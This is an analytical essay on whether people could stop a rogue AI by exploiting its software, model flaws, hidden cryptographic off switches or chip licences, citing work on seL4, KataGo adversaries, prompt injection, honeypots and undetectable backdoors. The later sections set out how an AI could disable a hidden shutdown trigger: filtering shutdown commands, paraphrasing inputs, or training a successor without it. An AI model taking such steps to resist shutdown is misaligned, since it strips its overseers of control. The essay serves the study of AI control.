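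The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or more than 20 lines for each line of C. At the same rate, a proof for a system of 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a large system interact in more ways.

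### Hackers against a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether methods like these protect real machines. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme hired a "red team" of professional hackers to attack a small quadcopter and Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Hartnett's Quanta magazine article *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016) compares taking over the original Little Bird to breaking into a home Wi-Fi network.

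The engineers divided the helicopter's software into compartments on top of seL4 instead of verifying all of it, and allowed each compartment to communicate only with those it needed. In the summer of 2015 the red team had six weeks with the aircraft and started with control of one compartment, but could not get out of it to reach the flight controls.

DARPA's contractors repeated the test in the air in February 2017, as Klein and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). During an autonomous flight, malicious software attacked the main computer from the camera system and from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. It took over some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely.

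Six weeks of failure by one human team is modest evidence by itself, particularly now that AI models can search much faster. The proof adds a reason to expect other attackers to fail too, as long as its assumptions hold.

Little Bird had exploitable flaws, consistent with the premise that every complex system is hackable, but the attackers in the trials used them and still did not get what they wanted. An AI's creators could likewise find a flaw in part of its software and still be unable to shut it down, if that part has no control over the rest.

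### What AI-written proofs have changed

The main obstacle to verifying more software has been the labour, and AI models can now do much of it. They sometimes write wrong proofs, but this does little harm because the proof checker rejects them. Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued on these grounds in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) that the difficult part would soon be writing the specification.

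In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write a program for each, with a proof that the program meets the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, which is also used for mathematical proofs. On an older Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these tasks were much smaller than a kernel, but models have improved a great deal since.

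A larger example followed early in 2026, when Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in that language. Claude also proved that if you compress any file of less than a gigabyte and then decompress it, you get the original back. De Moura, Lean's creator, describes the work in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026).

That theorem is useful, but a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. To exclude that, someone has to notice the missing requirement and add it. For a web browser or a hospital database, the list of requirements would be very long.

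### How verified systems have failed

Attackers and testers have found bugs in verified systems, mostly in places that the proofs didn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate to store data. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, two were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols themselves.

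Gopinathan reports a similar result for the Lean version of zlib in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). An AI agent that Gopinathan set to attack the library found a memory flaw in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found a way to crash a part of the library that nobody had verified.

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but some of the data it loaded stays in its cache, a small and very fast memory. Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in January 2018, makes the processor load data that depends on a secret while it is running these instructions. The attacker then works out the secret from differences in how long memory accesses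 take. A program can be correct line by line and still leak secrets, because the proofs assume the processor does only what the instructions say. The seL4 proofs about secrecy don't cover timing leaks.

In other cases the theorem was true but left out an important requirement. Researchers had proved that the procedure by which a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice. This resets a counter that the encryption depends on, which can expose the traffic. The key stayed secret, as the researchers had proved, but nobody had specified that a device must install it only once.

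Proofs about a program also don't cover the people who hold its passwords. If an administrator gives a password to an intruder posing as a colleague, a verified login program will let the intruder in, because it is meant to accept a valid password.

### Can defenders win without fixing everything?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects defenders to have the advantage in computer security eventually. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) discusses a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone by about 2030. He objects that the AI's powers of attack grow rapidly in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thinks the fast technical progress it describes would give defenders the advantage soon enough.

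Some figures from 2026 support him. An Anthropic programme that gives selected defenders early access to its models found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and criminals have exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of the year, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. But the editorial also cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

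Saxe gives two reasons why even a superintelligent AI couldn't fix every bug. The first is that programs and specifications never fully state what people want. In his example, a hospital allows only doctors who are US citizens to see certain records, but its software also lets nurse practitioners who are citizens see them. If nobody has written the rule down, nothing in the code looks wrong. An AI would have to ask the hospital, and the staff might first have to decide what the rule is.

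In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive describes the same weakness in today's models. She says they are good at finding large numbers of familiar bugs but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Her company earns its money from the work of human hackers, and she declined to predict how long their advantage would last.

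Saxe's second reason is that most modern programs are parts of systems shared by several organisations that don't show each other their code. An online shop, for example, may rely on a bank's payment service and another company's login service. The shop's engineers can prove that their own program is safe if those services behave as promised, but they can't prove that the services will do so. In principle, each company could prove that its own part is safe and publish exactly what it guarantees. The shop would then depend on every company doing this, and on the guarantees covering everything that matters.

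Saxe also points out that a security proof no longer applies when its assumptions fail. Suppose engineers prove that a program can't leak secrets as long as the data it receives is safe, and then let it download data from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the proof is still correct, but it no longer guarantees that the program won't leak secrets. A malicious AI also might not need a bug. Saxe imagines an AI that talks people into giving up their passwords and card details, uses them to rent more computers, and repeats the process.

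Buterin and Saxe disagree less than this suggests. Buterin only needs attacks to become too difficult to succeed on a large scale, even if some flaws remain. Saxe thinks defenders could now make it quite expensive for attackers to find a usable flaw first, particularly in the most widely used software. They differ on how much that would achieve. Saxe seems right that a hospital or an online shop can't eliminate "all the bugs" from its software, because the rules it must follow are vague and keep changing. His objections apply much less to a small component with a precise job, such as a kernel that keeps programs apart.

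### If an AI ran on verified software

Calling seL4 too simple to count, because it has fewer than 10,000 lines, doesn't account for Little Bird, which was certainly complex. Its engineers made the flight controls safe by keeping the part that everything depended on small. And if a system counts as complex only when nobody can verify it, the premise that every complex system is hackable is close to true by definition, and it will cover fewer systems as verification gets easier.

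An AI could run on the same kind of system, with the model, its tools and its serving software in separate compartments above a verified kernel. A bug in the tool that opens pictures would then let an attacker crash that tool, but the model would keep running. The first of the five conditions for a shutdown would fail, because the kernel would have no flaw that lets the creators take over the machine. They might still find one in the hardware or in the unverified code around the kernel.

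Today's AI systems are nowhere near free of exploitable flaws. They run on large general-purpose operating systems, often Linux. GPT-6 Cyber alone produced 948 working exploits for Linux that could give an ordinary user more control than the system permits. So anyone who needs to break into a machine that runs an AI this year has a reasonable chance of finding a way. That chance depends on how well people maintain the software, and it will shrink if Mozilla and Buterin are right. It would shrink faster if an AI hardened its own software. A plan to stop a dangerous AI by exploiting accidental flaws therefore gets weaker as computer security improves, and governments and companies are spending heavily to improve it.

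Verified software would not make the model itself correct. Nobody has a specification of what a large AI model should do with every text it might read, so nobody can prove that it behaves correctly. Lee and colleagues stopped web-browsing agents with hidden text. That text would work just as well on agents running on seL4, because the kernel would handle it as ordinary data that the agents have permission to read.

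## Are highly capable AI models themselves exploitable?

Lee and colleagues' hidden text exploited a flaw in the models, not in the software around them. Every copy of a model shares such flaws, so they seem more useful than server bugs to someone trying to stop an AI that runs on unfamiliar computers. But the most capable models might no longer have these flaws, and exploiting a flaw might not stop the AI.

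### Why a good model can fail on a chosen input

Training adjusts a model's weights until the model gives good answers on a large number of examples. This makes it reliable on inputs that resemble those examples, but not necessarily on inputs designed to make it fail. Researchers call such inputs, including Song's doctored stop sign, adversarial.

A tiny change to an image can have a large effect on a classifier's output. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.1. Someone who knows the weights can instead brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one by the same amount. These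 changes all push the total in the same direction, so it shifts by 10, a hundred times as much. Both pictures look unchanged to a person. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but over small changes they often behave much like one. Tests on ordinary pictures, even noisy ones, are unlikely to reveal the problem.

The game of Go provided the clearest test of whether such mistakes disappear as models improve, because programs had become far better at it than any person.

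### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it had learned by playing against itself and so had faced an opponent throughout its training.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but couldn't read the network's weights. When planning ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns little, so they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

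The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which instead lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This worked in 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, and in 72% when it examined ten million.

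The adversaries were bad at Go and lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, adding examples of the ring trick to the program's training. The repaired KataGo never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used, it won 92% of its games. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason.

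For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a different type of network, in case the old type was bad at recognising large shapes. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each repaired program.

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
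|---|---|---|
| Training on the known trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on the known trick | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when its opponent examined 4,096 positions per move. The 42% was achieved by a different attacker. Defending against any one known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much as the defence training. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

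Superhuman skill did not remove KataGo's flaws, and neither did the obvious repairs. But the experiments don't show that every capable AI must have a flaw that people can find. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go, but that these could have been very hard to find. They were fairly easy to find because the adversary could practise against a copy that never changed. An AI's creators could do the same if they kept the weights, which would help them find a flaw, the second of the five conditions for a shutdown.

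### Can developers fix prompt injection?

The best-studied flaw of this kind in today's language models is prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), the NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, explained why it is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. A language model receives its instructions and the web page it is reading as a single stream of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model separates the instructions from the page, so the NCSC thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

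According to The Record, the agency advises managing the remaining risk through careful design, for instance by limiting what people use these systems for.

OpenAI reached a similar view two weeks later. It wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), quoted in Fortune (2025), that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post also describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses against its own browser agent. The attacker works by trial and error, much as the Go adversaries did. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble manipulating a person, and less often simply tell the model to ignore its instructions.

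Measured success rates for attacks have nevertheless fallen a long way. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, while some rival models reached 92%. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on browser agents built on Opus 5 had failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports. The tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 differed, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show a clear decline.

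The headline's "may have solved" is slightly stronger than the data support. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes. Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming task. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

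Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. One attempt on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be above 99%. Some situations evidently resist almost every attempt, so someone trying to stop an AI this way couldn't rely on repeated attempts.

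People trying to shut down a rogue AI by hacking it would also need a much higher success rate than a criminal does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk. It is one for a customer whose agent can send emails or spend money, but an attack that works 1% of the time is nearly useless for shutting down a rogue AI.

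### Traps for AI attackers

Some defenders already turn these flaws against AI agents that break into networks. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, the earliest full system, which uses fake services with obvious weaknesses as decoys. When an agent breaks into a decoy, the decoy sends back an instruction that a person looking at the screen wouldn't see. One version of the instruction sends the agent into an endless tree of fake folders, where it wastes time and money. The other gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

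Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis with three hacking agents, built mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three easy targets, running each combination ten times. Without Mantis, the agents broke into the targets in six to ten of the ten runs. With it, they succeeded in less than 3% of runs, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95%.

Those models are now old, and newer ones resist such tricks better. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight hacking agents with two models each. The trap displayed a message saying that the agent needed a secret key, to get it to hand over its owner's key to the AI service it ran on. Agents did so in 9 of 48 runs, but in none of the 18 that used Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5. Those models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. One agent, Strix, was safe because its hacking tools ran in a sandbox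 that had no access to the key. The trap only reduced the success rate of attacks on the real target from 95.8% to 79.2%.

Attackers can also prepare their agents for decoys. In one test in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), an agent identified 97% of the decoys when it had a list of their typical signs, compared with 19% without the list. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can use such suspicions to skip likely decoys and focus on other machines.

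Defenders have responded by making the deception more convincing. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that builds its fake environment during the attack, in response to what the agent does. Four attacking models had three attempts each at 15 web applications, and none broke into a real one.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that relies less on the agent staying fooled. Once a visitor touches a decoy or otherwise reveals itself as an attacker, the system sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the website. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 real sites without this defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, a hacking program that criminals and spies have used, broke into 20 without it and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 runs with the defence were valid. In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defended sites,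 its attack worked on the copy instead of the real site.

A decoy is also no use if the agent has a better option. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, put decoys beside a real leaked password, and the agent ignored them and used the password. In a second experiment, a small model stole the protected records in 20 of 20 runs when the leak was open and in none when Ghifiardi closed it. Replacing the leak with a fake password prevented no more thefts than closing it, but let the system identify the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 runs. In a related test, a legitimate agent used the fake password too and lost its access.

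OpenAI recommends deception for a more modest purpose, to slow an attacking AI agent down. This gives people more time to stop it by other means. After OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, its researchers told the Black Hat security conference that an agent has to slow down if it can't tell whether a stolen password is real or a decoy that will raise an alarm. Tracebit, a company that sells such decoys, reported their remarks.

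### From a mistake to a shutdown

KataGo lost the game when an opponent used the ring trick, but it kept working and could start another. An AI's creators could likewise know of an input that reliably makes it fail and still have no way to disable it.

They would first have to get the input to the AI, which is the third of the five conditions. The traps deliver it because the attacker comes to the defender's network and has to read the replies. An AI that never visits the trap will never see the text. If an AI does read it, the text would still have to make the AI quit, or at least waste its time.

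The effect would also have to last. Reading a text doesn't change a model's weights, so the text affects the agent only while it remains in the material the model is working from. A program that restarts the agent with a fresh task removes it. Mantis kept repeating its instruction to hold agents in the endless folders, and counted a success if an agent was still there when the test ended after 30 rounds. That might be long enough to protect one server, but the test doesn't show that an agent would stay there for a day.

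Taking over the attacker's machine is more drastic, but in the Mantis experiments that machine only carried out the agent's commands. The models ran on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers and would have kept answering requests from other machines.

Many copies of an agent are harder to stop than one, even though they share the flaw, because each copy has to read the text. Suppose a text stops an agent 98% of the time, the best result Lee and colleagues achieved with any agent. If forty copies read it and respond independently, the chance that all of them stop is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Copies with the same weights may well respond alike, which could raise that chance. But they may also be doing different tasks and reading different things, and the test results for Claude show how much that matters.

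A capable AI could also filter what it reads. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a defence in which a separate language model checks incoming text and removes injected instructions before the agent sees them. This worked well even when the checking model was itself vulnerable to prompt injection, and against attacks designed to get around it. A rogue AI could use the same defence, or keep its important files out of reach of the tools that handle strangers' text, as Strix does.

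However, filtering makes an AI less capable. The Record mentions one proposed defence whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An AI that ignored everything strangers wrote would find it hard to trade, persuade people or look for new machines to break into. As long as it has to read material from the outside world, its creators have some chance of reaching it, but they couldn't rely on that in an emergency.

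Defenders would also have to meet the deadline. A trap set beforehand can work within seconds if the AI happens to encounter it, but finding a new attack after the trouble starts would take longer. In the Go experiments, the attacker that won 81% of its games took about 1,400 days of processor time to train, although many processors can share such work.

Developers are also trying to remove this flaw, so a developer that wants some text to reliably stop its models would probably do better to train them deliberately to stop when they read it.

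## Could developers hide an off switch that the AI cannot find or remove?

A developer who plants an off switch doesn't need an accidental flaw, but a capable AI might look for the switch and remove it. In an October 2025 talk he published as *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, suggested a way to hide his secret shutdown phrase, ROSEBUD456. The developer would use cryptography to hide the model's response to the phrase in its weights, so that even the model, examining its own weights, would need an astronomical amount of time to find the phrase.

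### How a digital signature can work as a trigger

The obvious method is to store a password in the model and compare everything the model reads with it. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues explain in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) that this is weak because anyone who reads the program can find the password, and anyone who learns it can reuse it.

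Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, avoid both problems with digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature, a string of characters that fits one particular message. Anyone with only the public verification key can check whether a signature fits a message, but can't feasibly produce a new one, even after seeing many signed messages.

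Their example is a bank that orders a model for approving loans from a dishonest supplier. The supplier builds the backdoor like this:

1. He generates the two keys and keeps the signing key to himself.
2. He trains an ordinary loan model.
3. He adds an extra part to the network that contains the verification key. It treats most of a loan application as a message, and the least important digits, such as the odd cents in the amounts, as a possible signature.
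4. If the signature fits the message, the extra part decides the outcome. Otherwise the ordinary model does.

The chance that the cents in an honest loan application form a valid signature is negligible, so the model behaves normally. A customer who pays the supplier learns which cents to write, and the bank approves the loan.

For an off switch, the message would be a signed order to stop, and the extra part would make the model halt. Someone who intercepted the order could resend it but couldn't forge a different one.

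An observer who can only give the model inputs and read its outputs can't detect this backdoor. The observer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

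Someone who reads the weights has a better chance of finding the off switch, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues didn't try to hide the part that checks signatures. An AI that studied its own weights might notice this part and realise that it has an off switch. It still couldn't work out a valid order to stop, but it could disable the switch without one by removing the part that checks signatures.

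### Hiding the trigger from someone who has the weights

Aaronson's proposal therefore needs a backdoor that stays hidden even from someone with the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues built one for a simple network with a single hidden layer. An honest trainer fills this layer with random numbers and adjusts only the weights after it. A dishonest trainer takes the numbers from a rigged generator, which gives them a faint regularity along one secret direction. Adding that direction to an input flips the sign of everything the layer computes, which reverses the model's decision.

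Telling the rigged numbers from genuine ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Some newer encryption methods also rely on these problems being hard. As with Thompson's compiler, inspecting the instructions doesn't reveal the backdoor. A customer could confirm that the trainer ran the right program on the right data and still receive a backdoored model.

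This version would make a poor off switch because the key holder adds the same secret key to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Aaronson also warns of technical problems with the paper, and credits Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa with identifying them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one that Christ and Gunn noticed in the lattice-based version. People without the secret key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than those made with it, so the key gives its holder no power that others lack, although the backdoor is still undetectable.

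Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that gives the key holder an advantage. It works in networks whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers. The trainer can use a secret key to turn any input into a quite different one that the network treats as almost identical. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell that the trainer had interfered, because honestly made networks of this kind contain such pairs of inputs too. The trainer has an advantage because finding these pairs is infeasible without the key.

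In small experiments, the trainer's pairs were hundreds of millions of times closer together than the closest that three search methods found. The proof of undetectability doesn't cover a backdoor that strong, although Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no practical test would detect it. This backdoor lets its owner disguise one input as another, which isn't enough to make a model stop.

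Kalavasis and colleagues come closest to what Aaronson wants. Their method works with any training procedure, including those for language models, but adds a final step called indistinguishability obfuscation, which turns the finished model into an equivalent program that nobody can understand. The trigger is hidden in ordinary-looking text. Someone with the weights can't detect the backdoor, and seeing it used doesn't help anyone use it on a new input.

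However, Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) still describes this kind of obfuscation as impractical. The backdoor is also undetectable only if developers obfuscate models that have no backdoor, because otherwise the obfuscation itself would look suspicious.

### Why ordinary training can't hide a trigger this well

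Developers normally change a model's behaviour by training it on examples, and researchers have already tested shutdown triggers trained into models this way. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this method can't give a trigger cryptographic protection.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 texts, each labelled to show whether it contains the trigger. If the model learns to react to the trigger, 1,000 labelled examples are enough to learn the rule. Someone else with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a program that recognises the trigger. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

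Kaneko tested this on four language models. When the rule was easy, the developer and the other side both became more successful, in step with each other, as they used more examples. Neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes that the other side has examples of the trigger, which an AI looking for its own off switch might not have. A single secret phrase that nobody has used could be very hard to find in practice. But the developer would be relying on the AI not being clever enough to find it, with no mathematical guarantee. To get a guarantee, the developer would have to put the trigger into the model another way, such as by writing the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that does this.

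### Undetectable doesn't mean unremovable

Aaronson's more fundamental objection applies even to a perfectly hidden trigger. An AI could prevent the trigger from working without ever finding it.

An AI could block a hidden off switch without finding it by filtering the model's commands before the software carries them out. For example, the secret phrase ROSEBUD456 might make the model output a command to end the program. An AI that controls the software could add a rule to discard any output that looks like a shutdown command, delete the last message, and resume from the point before it arrived. The rule doesn't mention ROSEBUD456, so it can work even if cryptography hides the phrase from the AI.

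A developer could make the effect less obvious. After reading the phrase, the model might seem to work normally but do its work badly. That would be harder to detect with a filter, although an AI could look for it by comparing the answers of several copies that had read different things.

The AI could also have another model paraphrase every incoming message. A signature is valid only for an exact string of characters, so paraphrasing would normally break it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse a similar defence for numerical inputs, which adds random noise before the model processes them. It works if the noise is large compared with the changes that the backdoor makes, but too much noise spoils the model's ordinary answers. They also note that error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some damage, can make the trigger more robust. An AI that writes software has to read some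 text unaltered, so the developer might hide a signed order in code.

In Aaronson's other example, an AI could train a successor to pursue the same goals without the hidden command, for instance by training it on the first model's answers. Nobody without the key can find an input that sets off the signature trigger, so those answers would almost certainly include no shutdowns for the successor to learn from. Hiding the trigger better would therefore make this method of removing it more reliable.

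Training a large model from scratch takes a lot of hardware, so an AI running on a few stolen servers probably couldn't do it. It might instead train its existing weights a little further, which Chen thought would easily remove a backdoor. This doesn't always work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method doesn't change its weights. However, an AI that tried to train such a network would soon notice that the weights weren't changing, and the developer couldn't update the model by ordinary training either.

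A filter needs far less hardware than a successor, so it seems the more serious problem. Aaronson leaves open how to define an unremovable backdoor, but suggests looking for one that a model can't remove without losing abilities that serve its goals.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Sometimes a backdoor can be provably removed without being detected. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

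They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 1,234 and 5,678, you pick a random number, say 4,321, instead of asking for the sum directly. You ask the program to add it to the first number and subtract it from the second, which should give 5,555 and 1,357. Then you ask it to add those two results, which should give 6,912, the answer you wanted. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer, it is almost certain to be correct.

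The method works because the program is given only random-looking sums, never the original question. Tampering with its answer to one particular sum therefore has no effect.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that versions of this method work on machine-learning models for certain simple tasks. In one such task, the correct answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. To get a trustworthy answer for a suspicious input, the method runs the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, then extrapolates from the two answers. It repeats this several times and takes the median. The user has to know beforehand that the task has this simple form, but doesn't have to trust the model or see its weights.

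An AI could in principle clean itself this way, but only if its work had a similarly simple structure. Nobody knows how to split a request such as "write a program that does this" into random requests whose answers can be combined into the right one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. So the proofs don't yet show how to defeat a trigger in a large language model, and an AI that wanted to get rid of one would do better to use a filter.

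### An off switch in the chip

Filters and successors both need chips to run, so a switch in the chips could stop the AI regardless of its weights or the software around it.

Two reports from January 2024 proposed controls of this kind, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. RAND suggested limiting how much processing each chip can do before its owner has to renew a licence, and which other chips it can communicate with. The second limit would make it harder to assemble stolen chips into a machine large enough to train a successor. The Center for a New American Security proposed similar controls and also wanted users to report what their chips had been processing.

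Unlike a secret phrase, a licence lets people stop the AI without finding it or sending it anything. They stop issuing licences, and the chips stop working when their current licences expire. This removes the third of the five conditions for a shutdown, that the creators can reach the AI, but it makes the deadline harder to meet. If a licence covers 30 days of continuous work, chips that an AI seizes at a random moment will run for another 15 days on average. Shorter licences would stop the AI sooner, but a fault at the licensing office would also stop everyone else's chips sooner.

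The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* applies the same principle to the model itself. It proposes training and running the AI entirely on encrypted data, using a technique that allows computation without decryption. Several custodians would each hold a piece of the key, and a minimum number of them would have to cooperate to read the AI's output or give it new input. With five custodians and a minimum of three, any three could cut the AI off by destroying their pieces. Someone who stole a copy of the weights would have nothing useful without the key.

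Readers replied that a physical switch for the server room would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the AI could manipulate the custodians, who have to read its output to judge whether it is behaving. The author agreed that people were the most vulnerable part of the scheme, and listed the enormous amount of computing required as another problem. The AI might also break the encryption, which depends on unproved assumptions like those behind hidden triggers.

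### A switch for the owner is a target for everyone else

In August 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, publicly rejected the idea of built-in kill switches. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says that Nvidia's chips have none. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the post followed a summons from a Chinese regulator, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure its customers. Anthropic, too, has stated that it keeps no remote kill switch.

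NVIDIA points out that its chips also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. Someone who stole control of a universal switch could turn all of these off at once. A company can usually repair software with an update, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that old chips could keep a flaw in such a mechanism as long as they remain in use.

Both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted phone calls and data but gave the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in this access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

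If every complex system is hackable, so is the off switch. That is a strong reason not to rely on a secret way into the chip, because anyone who discovers the secret can use it. Cryptography reduces the risk. A chip could accept only signed licences or stop orders, and contain the key for checking signatures but not the key for making them. An attacker who took the chip apart and read everything in it still couldn't sign an order.

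The attacker would then have to steal the signing key or find a flaw in the part that checks signatures. Splitting the key makes it harder to steal. Suppose three of five officials must act together to send a stop order, and an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of them, independently. The chance of compromising at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one official held the whole key. But a flaw in the signature check would let the attacker bypass all five.

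That mechanism has a small, precisely defined job, so engineers can formally verify it. The proof would cover the design, but not mistakes or sabotage in the factory. Nvidia's objection is therefore convincing against hidden or hastily designed switches, but it doesn't show that every switch must be easy to attack. Even a well-made switch would leave hospitals and foreign governments dependent on whoever holds the keys. Nvidia compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake.

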